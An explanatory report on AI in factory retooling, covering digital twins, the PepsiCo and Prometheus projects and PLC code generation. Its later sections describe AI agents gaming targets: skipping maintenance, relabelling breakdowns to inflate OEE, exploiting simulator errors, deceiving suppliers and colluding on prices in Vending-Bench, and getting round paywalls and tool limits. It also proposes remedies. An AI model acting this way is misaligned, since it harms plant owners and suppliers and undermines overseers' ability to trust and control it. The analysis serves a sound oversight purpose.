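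Old plants rarely keep all this information in one place. PepsiCo, an early user, began with older sites whose systems were disconnected, according to ABI Research's *PepsiCo and Siemens Demonstrate Success with Digital Twin Composer*. Some information isn't in any system. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos gave precision casting as an example at a conference in November 2026. Foundry workers still search X-ray images for cracks and then add insulation to parts of the mould by trial and error, according to 宇航猿 (2026), in *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI”*. A digital twin of such a foundry could reproduce the layout accurately and still omit what the workers know about cracks. Many traditional factories also lack basic digital monitoring.

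AI can speed up the recording of a plant's existing equipment by identifying machines in scans and reading old drawings. But a model that reads 99% of dimensions correctly will still misread about two on a drawing with 200, so someone has to measure the machine itself before the plant orders anything that must fit it.

### Generating and simulating alternatives

Suppose a drinks plant wants more output from a line with three machines. The filler can handle 600 bottles a minute, the packer 540, and the palletiser, which stacks the packed cases, 450. When everything runs steadily, the slowest machine sets the rate of the line:

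*R* = min(*r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃) = 450

A faster filler wouldn't raise the line's rate, because the palletiser limits it. A palletiser that handles 600 bottles a minute would raise the rate by 20%, from 450 to 540, and the packer would then become the limit. If wear has slowed the packer to 480, the plant would pay for the new palletiser but gain less than 7%.

Real lines also stop when machines break down. If each of three machines works 95% of the time, independently of the others, and there is no room to store bottles between them, the whole line runs only about 86% of the time (0.95³). A simulation can generate random breakdowns and follow the bottles through the line. An agent can then vary the layout, machine speeds and storage space, simulate each version and keep the ones that score best. An engineer decides what the agent may vary and how to score the results. The agent may find a layout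 that scores well only because of a mistake in the simulator.

Designing a product, or a tool such as a die, takes a different kind of simulation. Heat, stress and airflow follow partial differential equations, which relate the way a quantity changes at each point to its values nearby. For heat in a solid, the equation is

∂*T*/∂*t* = *α*∇²*T*

where *T* is temperature, *t* is time and *α* measures how quickly heat spreads through the material. A conventional program divides the part into small cells and calculates each cell's temperature, one time step after another. Halving the width of the cells produces eight times as many of them, and the simplest methods then need time steps a quarter as long, so the work grows 32-fold.

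Some AI engineering tools speed this up with programs called neural operators, as Deutscher explains in *Jeff Bezos' Prometheus raises $12B to accelerate industrial engineering projects* (2026). Engineers typically train a neural operator on problems that a conventional program has already solved. It learns to estimate the answer directly from the shape, material and conditions, so an agent can screen many designs in the time the conventional program needs for one. The estimates are least reliable for designs unlike those in the training data, and a company retooling for a new product may want such a design. Engineers can reduce the risk by checking the best few candidates with the conventional program.

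### The PepsiCo project

The best-known attempt to use these methods on existing plants is a collaboration that PepsiCo announced in January 2026 with Siemens and the chip maker NVIDIA. Demand is rising, and PepsiCo (2026) wants to "retool and optimize" its current sites because it considers conventional expansion slow and costly. It describes AI agents as "co-designers" that simulate, test and refine changes to a facility before any building work. Teams at two of the companies optimised and validated new configurations within weeks, so people appear to have stayed in charge of the designs.

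The companies report three main results, each of which needs something to compare it with.

| Claimed result | Comparison needed |
|---|---|
| 20% more throughput "on initial deployment" | The same line's output before the change, with similar products and shifts |
| 10% to 15% less capital spending | What PepsiCo would have spent without the digital twin |
| Up to 90% of potential problems found before physical changes | All the problems, including those that appeared after installation |

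Siemens and PepsiCo published these figures in almost identical words. In their announcements, neither company says who measured them or gives a starting figure for output, spending or problems. Both mention a performance baseline, but they set it by simulating the plants, so the 20% may partly come from comparing one simulation with another.

It is also unclear how much of the 20% is extra output from a real line. PepsiCo writes that the approach has "already delivered" the increase, but ABI Research describes this phase of the project as modelling, simulating and optimising three pilot plants. ABI also says PepsiCo does not yet have a live, closed-loop twin, one that continuously exchanges data with the factory. On a strict definition, PepsiCo had detailed simulation models rather than digital twins.

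The 90% figure is the hardest to interpret because it depends on when the counting stops. If a simulation finds 45 problems and installation reveals five more, the simulation found 90% of them. If another 20 appear during the first year of production, the share it found falls to 64%. The companies also said "up to" 90%, so the figure is a best case. ABI Research omits "up to" when it repeats the figure, which makes the result look more general than the companies claimed.

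The reduction in capital spending is plausible. In the drinks-line example, a simulation would stop the plant from buying a faster filler that added no output. PepsiCo similarly attributes the savings to hidden capacity and to testing investments virtually. But a plant whose engineers already knew that the palletiser was the bottleneck would have saved nothing, so the figure depends heavily on how good the original plans were.

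### Prometheus

PepsiCo's agents rearrange equipment that engineers already understand. Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos leads with former Google X executive Vik Bajaj, wants AI to design the equipment and products as well. It raised $12 billion in June 2026, at a $41 billion valuation, to build what Bezos calls an "artificial general engineer" (Hoffman, 2026, *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things*). Bajaj wants to cover engineering "end to end", from the first design decisions to how a factory makes the product (Quartz, 2026).

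Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026) describes the company as initially focused on using AI to improve machinery and processes before production starts, including prototyping. In prototyping, a company makes a few items to test a design, often with 3D printers, so mistakes cost much less than they would on a finished production line.

Bezos told Hoffman that he wanted ten engineers to finish in one year a project that now takes 100 engineers ten years. That would reduce the labour from 1,000 engineer-years to ten. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Such A Funny Idea*, reports his November claim that Prometheus's tools had designed analog chips and radios in 12 hours, work that would take a team of 10 to 20 people months. 宇航猿 gives the usual time as six to nine months and includes valves among the designs. By these figures, 12 hours of computing replaced 60 to 180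 person-months of work.

The accounts differ on what the system finished in those 12 hours. Tiarsmith and 宇航猿 both refer to designs, whereas Faisal (2026), in *Jeff Bezos Is Back as a CEO*, refers to completed simulations, which would be a much smaller achievement. Faisal's wording may just be a loose paraphrase. The claim is a company executive's estimate of his own product's speed, and none of the three accounts includes a trial in which engineers and the system worked from the same specification, or test results from a manufactured chip.

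Prometheus has also tried a problem that looks harder, redesigning NASA's Mars helicopter. An engineer who had worked on the helicopter gave the system the task in a single sentence. The system compared a four-rotor craft, a fixed-wing aircraft and a helicopter with two rotors on one shaft, and chose the last, which closely resembles the real helicopter. It worked out details such as blade width for the thin Martian air, and asked the engineer questions when the request was unclear, according to 宇航猿. This is a good sign that the system can connect different parts of a design. But NASA's helicopter has already flown and its design is public, so the system may have learned the answer in training. A better test would use a machine that nobody has designed yet, followed by a prototype.

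Outside use is limited so far. Blue Origin, Bezos's rocket company, has tested the tools privately on two projects. Bezos called it a "case study for a customer", according to Axios, but a company with the same owner is much easier to win over than a manufacturer that has to justify the purchase. By November, Prometheus had about 250 employees and had not announced a release date.

Prometheus's biggest difficulty may be getting training data. Manufacturers rarely publish the settings and test results that make a process work, and Bezos himself advises them to guard such data. Prometheus makes most of its own data, largely with simulations, and gets some from manufacturers it declined to name to Hoffman. Simulated data is plentiful and doesn't expose anyone's secrets, but a model trained on it can learn only the physics in the simulator, which may not include the behaviour that foundry workers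 correct for by trial and error. The breadth of the company's goal is another problem. An early Prometheus researcher said anonymously that there was no such thing as "one general engineer".

Even if the 12-hour claim is accurate, it applies to only part of a project. Suppose a new valve takes eight months to design and another 16 months to prototype, test, certify and prepare for production. Cutting the design time to 12 hours makes that stage almost 500 times faster, but shortens the whole project by only a third, from 24 months to about 16. Faster design could also shorten the later stages if it leads to fewer failed prototypes, or lengthen them if engineers send many more designs to the same test benches.

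### Choosing a design

Simulation usually leaves several acceptable designs, and an agent can rank them by cost, output, floor space or energy use. Managers still have to decide how much each of these matters and whether to spend the money. A common measure is net present value, which counts later income as worth less than income today:

*NPV* = −*I* + Σ *m*/(1 + *i*)*ᵗ*, summed over years *t* = 1 to *n*

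Here *I* is the initial cost, *m* the extra profit each year, *i* the yearly discount rate and *n* the number of years the extra output sells. Suppose the new palletiser costs €1.2 million and adds €400,000 a year in profit, and the company discounts at 8%. The investment gains about €397,000 if demand lasts five years, but loses about €487,000 if it lasts only two.

Even a digital twin that models every machine accurately doesn't help estimate *n*. An agent can forecast demand, but a small change in the forecast can reverse the ranking of the designs, and the agent's report may show only the winning one. Managers should see how long demand has to last before each option pays for itself, which in this example is a little under four years.

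People who know the plant can also reject a design for reasons the score leaves out. The new palletiser might block the only route a forklift can use to remove the packer's motor. The simulation would show no loss of output until the motor failed. An engineer can add a condition that the route stay clear and ask for new designs, which is cheap at this stage because the plant has not ordered anything.

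### Turning a design into orders and controller code

The chosen design becomes a list of parts, a set of drawings and a sequence of work orders. Language models can help compile these and compare them with suppliers' quotations. Siemens is adding assistants to its engineering software, one meant to make product data easier to find in Teamcenter and another to automate compliance work in Polarion. An engineer normally approves the drawings, and a buyer commits the money.

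During a redesign, a purchasing agent can do its own job perfectly and still buy the wrong thing. If it takes the conveyor height from a superseded drawing, the supplier will build a palletiser that matches the order but is the wrong height for the line. Checking the invoice against the order and the delivery won't reveal the error, because all three are based on the same wrong height.

The new machine also needs code for its programmable logic controller. A simple instruction for the conveyor that feeds the palletiser might be:

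`Run := Start AND NOT GuardOpen AND NOT PalletiserFull;`

The controller recalculates many times a second whether to run the conveyor. The conveyor moves only if an operator has started it, the safety guard is closed and the palletiser has room. If a language model leaves out the last condition, the code will still compile, and the conveyor will run normally until the palletiser fills up and cases begin to jam.

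A compiler catches only errors in the form of the code, so engineers can add a model checker, a program that examines every state the code can reach. They give it a rule, such as "whenever the guard is open, the conveyor is off", and it either proves the rule or returns a sequence of events that breaks it. The model checker would find a missing guard condition but would miss the jam unless someone had also written a rule about a full palletiser.

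*LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that asked a language model to write controller code, ran the result through a grammar checker, a compiler and a model checker, and used the errors, along with feedback from a user, to guide further attempts. The rate of successful generation rose from 47% to 72%, and experts' ratings of the code rose from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10. The researchers also tried the system on a small model factory.

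The 72% figure is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because GPT-4 was among the strongest models in the test. The researchers also refined their prompts and gave some models extra training, so the checks alone don't explain the improvement. The more lasting finding is that tools outside the model can catch errors and help it correct them.

Before loading the code into a real controller, engineers can use it to run the virtual line in the digital twin. They can open a virtual guard or fill the virtual palletiser and see whether the conveyor stops. This test relies on the same plant record as the design, so it can miss errors in that record. If the record has the guard sensor wired the wrong way round, code that stops the virtual conveyor when the guard opens will let the real conveyor run with the guard open.

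### Installing and testing the equipment

People do most of the installation. They disconnect the old machine, move the new one into place, wire it and check each sensor and motor separately. Then they usually run the line empty at low speed, add product, and raise the speed in stages. AI mainly gives advice. Siemens announced a project with Meta to give shop-floor workers spoken guidance and safety information through smart glasses, but the announcement includes no results.

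Installation also creates new errors in the digital twin. A fitter may move a pipe by 20 centimetres to clear a beam that the scan missed, or an engineer may slow a conveyor because cases tip over on a bend. Both changes can be sensible, but if nobody enters them in the twin, the next redesign will use the old pipe position and conveyor speed.

These physical tests limit how much a company can gain by speeding up the earlier steps. 宇航猿 points out that a chatbot's mistake may spoil some marketing copy, whereas a mistake in an engineering model could cause a valve to burst under pressure or ruin a whole batch of chips. More computing power doesn't remove the need to test a valve or satisfy a regulator, but a good simulation can find faults before the expensive tests begin.

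Siemens and NVIDIA have the most ambitious plan for joining all six steps. They aim to build the world's first "fully AI-driven, adaptive manufacturing sites", starting in 2026 with Siemens's electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. According to Automation World's *Siemens Unveils Three Major AI Initiatives*, the technology is supposed to optimise the factory's operations from planning and design to deployment and production. Automation World also describes the Erlangen work as balancing the power, cooling and automation needs of dense computing, which sounds more like a plan for a data centre than for an electronics line.

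The January announcement presents Erlangen as a "first blueprint" but gives no figures for its output, downtime or speed of retooling. Foxconn, HD Hyundai, Kion and PepsiCo were evaluating some of the same technology at the time, which shows commercial interest but not that the technology works. "Fully AI-driven" could describe a factory where agents propose every change and engineers approve each one, or a factory where agents rewrite controller code on their own. To show which kind Erlangen has become, Siemens would need to publish the changes its agents made and how many of them people approved, altered or rejected.

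## When an agent meets the target and harms the plant

An agent that schedules a press, buys steel or proposes a new layout works towards a target that someone wrote down, such as lower cost or higher output. No target captures everything a plant needs, so an agent can score well on the stated target while defeating its purpose. This is called specification gaming. It doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive, and it differs from an ordinary mistake because the agent's actions do raise the score.

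The problem is older than language models. A program trained by reinforcement learning can settle on an unintended way of earning a high reward, which researchers call reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers must design training tasks carefully to prevent it. *Reward hacking* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2025) provides four simulated tasks with flawed rewards so that researchers can study the problem. Two of the tasks involve controlling traffic and monitoring blood glucose.

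### Three ways to game a target

The score an agent receives for an action *a* can be written as

*S*(*a*) = *V*(*a*) + *e*(*a*)

where *V* is the action's real value to the plant and *e* is the error in the score. An agent that searches for the highest *S* will find actions with a high value, a large error in their favour, or both.

The error can arise because the target omits something important, such as wear on a machine. It can also come from a measurement the agent can influence, for example by choosing how to classify a stoppage. If the agent picks plans by simulating them, the simulator can be the source. The remedy depends on the source. For example, adding wear to the target won't help if the agent can edit the wear records.

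### Skipping maintenance on a press

Suppose a press earns $2,000 an hour and stops for eight hours of maintenance every month. An agent maximising the quarter's earnings can cancel all three stops and run the press for 24 more hours, which adds $48,000. But skipping the stops raises the chance of a $600,000 breakdown by 15 percentage points, an expected loss of $90,000. On average the plant loses $42,000, though the quarter's accounts may show only the gain.

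Skipping maintenance is sometimes right. In this example, it pays if it raises the chance of a breakdown by less than eight percentage points. A plant that will scrap the press in a retooling next month may be right to cancel the last maintenance stop. But an agent whose target contains only earnings will cancel the stops however high the risk.

A controller trained by reinforcement learning can make the same choice even if its score includes breakdowns, because training gives later scores less weight. Suppose each day counts for 1% less than the day before, and the breakdown would happen on day 180. The $600,000 then counts as about $98,000, and 15% of that is less than $15,000. The earnings from skipping the stops on days 30, 60 and 90 still count as about $27,000, so the controller learns to skip the stops.

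### Relabelling breakdowns

Many plants track overall equipment effectiveness, or OEE, which multiplies three ratios:

*OEE* = availability × performance × quality

Availability is running time divided by planned production time. Performance is output divided by what the machine would have made in that running time at its ideal speed. Quality is the share of output that is good.

Suppose a press has 480 minutes of planned production and breaks down for 60 of them. Its ideal speed is ten panels a minute, so it could make 4,200 panels in the remaining 420 minutes. It makes 3,780, of which 3,591 are good. An agent then relabels 40 minutes of the breakdown as planned downtime, which removes those minutes from the planned production time.

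| | Before relabelling | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Planned production time | 480 minutes | 440 minutes |
| Running time | 420 minutes | 420 minutes |
| Availability | 87.5% | 95.5% |
| Performance | 90% | 90% |
| Quality | 95% | 95% |
| OEE | 74.8% | 81.6% |
| Good panels | 3,591 | 3,591 |

OEE rises by almost seven points, although nothing has changed on the factory floor. The agent may not have to enter anything plainly false. If a fitter greased the press while waiting for a spare part, someone could argue that part of the stoppage was maintenance.

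The agent can also raise its score by lowering the ideal speed in the records. If it changes that speed from ten panels a minute to nine, performance rises from 90% to 100% even though the line runs no faster. A plant could avoid the dispute over labels by dividing good panels by the length of the whole shift, including all stoppages. But maintenance would then lower the score as much as a breakdown of the same length, so the agent would have a new reason to skip maintenance.

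### Exploiting errors in a simulator

An agent that tests layouts in a digital twin normally picks the one with the highest simulated output. Even small random errors in the simulator tend to make that layout look better than it is, and the overestimate grows with the number of layouts tested. If the layouts are all equally good and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2% of output, the best-looking of ten layouts will appear about 3% better than it is, on average. With 1,000 layouts, the figure is about 6.5%.

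Systematic errors can do more damage. If a simulator of a drinks plant doesn't model cases tipping over on a bend, the agent can keep raising the conveyor's speed until something else in the simulation limits it. The plant would discover the omission when cases fell off the real conveyor. An engineer planning the line by hand would probably never have tried such a speed, so the omission could have stayed in the model for years without doing harm.

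### How often current models cheat

The most useful comparison of current models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests gives 20 models ordinary tasks and measures the share of runs in which the agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal, and crossing a boundary.

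| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. An agent asked to clear floor space in a press shop could similarly scrap another department's dies.

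The choice of model clearly matters, but the scores are not failure rates for a factory. A test of cheating needs tasks where cheating is possible, and many routine plant changes may offer no opportunity for it. An average also doesn't show how cheating varies between scenarios. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, but a plant whose daily work resembled that one scenario would have a serious problem. The estimates are also imprecise, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Faisal adds that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

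The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that all five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated without being prompted to, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI treats its measured rates as lower bounds because the language model that reviewed the agents' reasoning and actions may have missed some cases.

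### Deceiving suppliers and fixing prices

Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business from Andon Labs, is closer to industrial purchasing. An agent starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email and runs the business for a simulated year. The score in *Vending-Bench 2* is the bank balance at the end, which leaves out any later consequences, such as a lawsuit or a supplier refusing to deal with the business again.

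Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how three models treated their suppliers. Opus 5.5 calculated fake price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. None of the three colluded on prices.

Other models did collude. Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes, took part in schemes to coordinate prices, and then broke 11 truces with its competitors, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It once identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed dividing up products or setting minimum prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals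 in simulated vending competition* (2026). In other business simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, the company reports in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

These results don't establish that dishonesty increases earnings. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 both deceived suppliers, but GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 over six solo runs and Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235. An earlier model, Opus 4.8, behaved better than its predecessors and earned less than Opus 4.7, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* suggests that part of the drop had a different cause. At its highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7. This filled its working memory faster, so it had to condense its notes more often and may have forgotten more.

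Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised that it was in Vending-Bench and recalled details from the paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap, placed only small orders and missed out on wholesale prices. A model might lie more readily if it believes its suppliers are fictional, or it might behave better because it expects someone to read the transcript. The simulation can't distinguish between these possibilities, but it does show that leading models can deceive a supplier and sometimes do so without being told to.

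A steel buyer's agent that used the same tactics might get a lower price this year. If the mill found out, it could supply the plant last in the next shortage, and the purchasing score would not show that the agent's tactics were the reason.

### Working around restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers actions on real websites. In October, the company reported that Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a web-fetching tool. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* reports that Claude requested a token and queried a dashboard of Georgia vote totals that is normally available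 for a fee. The totals were public, and Claude did not alter any voter records.

Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It found most of the cases by reviewing transcripts from July 2026 onwards, and it did not publish the number of incidents or the share of runs that contained one, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. The report is therefore good evidence that the behaviour happens, but it can't be used to estimate how often. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring tools are reliable.

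Claude found ways past the fee and the fetching tool's limits instead of stopping to ask. A purchasing agent could do the same with a spending limit. If it may spend no more than $10,000 per order and needs a $27,000 die insert, it could split the purchase into three $9,000 orders. Each order would be within the limit, and nobody would have approved the purchase. A limit on total spending per supplier and project would block this particular trick.

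### Evidence from factories

These cases come from software tasks, simulated shops and websites, not working factories, and they don't establish that specification gaming has caused a loss at industrial scale. Pan and colleagues' tasks resemble process control more closely, but they are simulations with flaws the researchers chose.

One possible example comes from scheduling, where Albrecht and colleagues found ten impossible results for a learned dispatching rule. The training program may have exploited an error in the simulator, or the developers may have miscalculated.

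Public incident collections are a poor source of factory cases. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. An automated classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and rated 121 of all 3,607 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and they come from GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong, where programmers are much more likely to post than maintenance engineers. A manufacturer would also have commercial reasons not to disclose that its agent had ruined a press.

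### Managers game targets too

A plant manager can skip maintenance to improve a quarter's earnings, or describe a breakdown as planned work. Factories had these problems long before they had agents, and the two worked examples would make as much sense with a manager in place of the agent. Replacing managers with agents might even reduce gaming, but no one has published a comparison of the two in a plant.

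Agents do differ from managers in speed and scale. A manager who cancels maintenance has to tell the crew, and someone may object. A scheduling agent with access to 40 presses could cancel maintenance on all of them overnight. Based on the figures in the earlier example, this would add $1.92 million to the quarter's earnings and cause an expected $3.6 million in breakdowns, with about six more presses failing than usual. Forty copies of an agent with the same target may well all make the same choice, which 40 managers probably would not.

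Gaming can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. After seeing a cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

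People also copy their colleagues' tricks, but managers who see a colleague fired for falsifying records have a reason not to try it, which Vaid's agents lacked. The experiments used tasks with automated checks, and agents that schedule presses might share less of their work. But a company that lets its plants' agents learn from a shared record of past decisions is creating the conditions in which cheating spread in the experiments.

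Agents compare best with managers in how easily their misconduct can be detected. A manager who plans to mislead head office rarely writes the plan down, but *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that in 72% of cheating episodes the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale, often presenting the cheat as legitimate problem-solving. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases, includes 25 that combined overreach with deception. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

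An owner can also run an agent through the same situation 100 times before giving it any authority, which is impossible with a manager. These advantages depend on someone reading the logs and running the tests. Asking the agent whether it cheated is a much weaker check, given how most of AISI's models answered.

### Why the damage appears late

When an agent sells at a loss, the loss appears in the accounts within days, but skipped maintenance can take months to cause a failure, and until then every report looks better than before. Suppose the chance of a breakdown is 5% a quarter with maintenance and 20% without. If that risk stays constant, a press that never gets maintenance has a 41% chance of running for a year without a breakdown, and the agent's score improves by $192,000.

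To see the difference in its breakdown records under the usual statistical standards, a company would have to compare about 70 presses with maintenance and 70 without over a quarter. Few plants have that many similar presses, and by the time the records were convincing, the company would already have paid for several breakdowns. The obvious explanation for each breakdown would be the age of the press rather than an agent's change to the schedule in the spring.

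Wear can also damage the product before it stops the machine. A die that runs too long without regrinding may leave small burrs on the panels. The press's output stays high, but another department pays to remove the burrs.

The harm from scrapping a tool is the hardest to notice, because it doesn't appear until somebody needs the tool. Suppose an agent has a target for reducing storage costs, so it scraps a set of dies that has not run for 18 months, which saves $6,000 a year. Two years later, a customer orders spare panels for an old model. A replacement set of dies costs $900,000, as much as 150 years of storage, and takes ten months to make. By then the plant may have replaced the agent, and the savings will already be in the budget.

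Retooling makes this harm harder to trace. New machines have no breakdown history to compare against, and engineers expect faults in the first months. If a plant introduces an agent and a new press at the same time, engineers can mistake the extra faults the agent causes for normal startup problems.

### Remedies and their limits

A plant can add the omitted cost to the target. In the maintenance example, it could charge the agent $90,000 for skipping the three stops, or $3,750 for each hour of maintenance lost. Since an hour of production earns $2,000, the agent would keep the stops. But the result depends on the estimated risk. If engineers estimate that skipping the stops raises the risk by six percentage points instead of 15, the charge falls to $1,500 an hour and the agent skips maintenance again. For a new press, the estimate may be little more than a guess.

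Where the risk is uncertain, a fixed rule may work better than a price. The plant could make the stops compulsory unless a maintenance engineer agrees to move one. This will sometimes waste production time on a press that didn't need attention, but the agent can't override the rule with an optimistic forecast. Neither a price nor a rule covers harms nobody thought of. An agent that must keep its maintenance stops might instead raise OEE by scheduling long runs of easy panels while customers wait for the difficult ones.

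Another remedy is to give someone else control of the measurement. The press's controller can log when it stops, the maintenance department can enter the reason, and the agent can have read-only access to both records. This would prevent the relabelling in the OEE example. It works less well if the maintenance department has its own target for reducing breakdowns, because the department then has an incentive to relabel stops too.

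Experiments in software suggest that closing off obvious opportunities to cheat is worthwhile. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that simple changes to the agents' environment cut the rate of cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, implying a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%, without reducing success at the tasks. However, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on versions where an honest solution was harder to find. A plant that demands 95% OEE from a press capable of 80% sets that kind of task. The agent should be able to report that the target is out of reach, and someone has to be willing to lower it.

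A second model can check the agent's work for cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a language model was highly effective at spotting clear cases in programming tasks, and that extra tests hidden from the agent added little. Relabelling a breakdown is often less clear-cut, and a reviewer that sees only the records may be unable to tell why the press stopped.

Rejecting a bad proposal is also not enough if other agents can see it. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. A company should therefore keep rejected proposals where its auditors can read them and its other agents can't.

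Engineers can test the best few designs from a simulation in a separately built simulator, then try the winner at low speed on the real line. The physical test can reveal errors that both simulators share, but it is slower, and a week-long test won't show some of the harm, such as wear.

Regular inspections can provide some of that evidence earlier. If the plant measures die wear and bearing vibration every month and lowers the agent's score for any unusual increase, skipped maintenance can affect the score before the press breaks. After a retooling, engineers first have to establish the new press's normal vibration level while it is still receiving full maintenance.

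## Dependencies missing from the records an agent uses

An agent with a well-chosen target can still do harm if the records it uses omit something the plant or supply chain relies on. Such a hidden dependency may be a physical part, a supplier further up the chain, or the AI model that runs the agent. Collecting more data helps only if somebody has written the dependency down or an instrument can detect it.

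### The bypass pipe at Flixborough

On 1 June 1974, an explosion destroyed a chemical works at Flixborough in Lincolnshire, England, and killed 28 people. A badly designed modification caused the explosion. *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), the report of the official inquiry, describes the modification.

The works made caprolactam, the raw material for a type of nylon. In one section, cyclohexane, a liquid with many of the properties of petrol, flowed through six reactors at 155°C and about 9.5 times atmospheric pressure. Each reactor stood 14 inches lower than the one before it, so gravity moved the liquid along. The short pipes between them had bellows, flexible sections that allow for expansion.

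On the evening of 27 March, cyclohexane began leaking from Reactor 5, which turned out to have a crack about six feet long. The next morning, managers decided to remove the reactor, connect Reactor 4 directly to Reactor 6 and restart the plant. The reactors' openings were 28 inches across, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. Because the openings were at different heights, workers welded three lengths of this pipe into a dog-leg and bolted it between two bellows. Engineers had checked that the pipe could carry the flow and that a straight pipe of that size could withstand the pressure. They made no calculations for the bent pipe, and its only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. The plant was running again by 1 April.

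The bend mattered because the pressure pushed on the two ends of the pipe in opposite directions. In a straight pipe, these thrusts would have been in line and cancelled out. In the dog-leg they were a distance 2*e* apart, so they tried to turn the pipe. With the centres of the bellows 2*L* apart, a sideways force at each one had to resist the turning:

*F* = *PAe*/*L*

Here *P* is the pressure and *A* the effective area of the bellows. The thrust *PA* was about 38 tonnes and the sideways force *F* about 2.8 tonnes. Bellows in normal service should carry no sideways force. Scaffold poles supported the pipe from below, but nothing held it down or stopped it moving sideways.

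The bellows manufacturer warned in its guide against using two bellows out of line without adequate support for the pipe. Nobody at the plant consulted the guide. The works engineer had left early in the year, and the company had not found a replacement. The Department of Employment inquiry concluded that no mechanical engineer on site had the qualifications and authority to deal with such a problem. The managers at the meeting treated the connection as a "routine plumbing job". One engineer sketched a proper support, but he didn't insist on it and nobody built it.

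Workers tested the pipe for leaks at 9 kg/cm², slightly above the working pressure of 8.8. The relevant British Standard called for a strength test above 11 kg/cm², the pressure at which the safety valves opened. The inquiry believed that such a test would almost certainly have broken the assembly and prevented the disaster. The pipe failed two months later during a restart, under conditions harsher than it had faced before but no harsher than careful operators could be expected to allow. The escaping cyclohexane formed a cloud and exploded, and eighteen of those killed were in the control room.

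### Why more readings would not have helped

The bypass ran without trouble from 1 April to 29 May. More frequent measurements of pressure, temperature and flow would probably have made the plant look safe. A digital twin that included the new pipe could have predicted the flow correctly without showing that the pipe lacked supports, because their absence didn't affect the flow until the pipe gave way.

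Better records of the pipe would have helped, but only partly. The inquiry spent almost a week hearing scaffolders, fitters and other workers describe the poles around it, because nobody had drawn them. Engineers who built a replica used a 43-inch length for the supporting poles under the pipe, but the inquiry later concluded that the real length was six and a half feet. According to the Department of Employment, even with perfect measurements, engineers in 1974 could not have reliably calculated the pressure at which the assembly would become unstable. They could still have known from the guide that the design was unacceptable.

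The original crack also had a hidden cause. Workers had used nitrate-treated cooling water to dilute small leaks of cyclohexane, and the nitrate corroded the stressed steel. Management did not know this could happen. A plant's records can list every pipe and valve but omit the water that workers spray on them if nobody thinks the water matters.

The inquiry recommended that companies design, build, test and maintain modifications to the same standards as the original plant. Today's management-of-change reviews derive partly from its recommendations. Retooling consists largely of modifications, often made under pressure to restart production, so drawings tend to be least reliable when an agent is using them to plan the next step.

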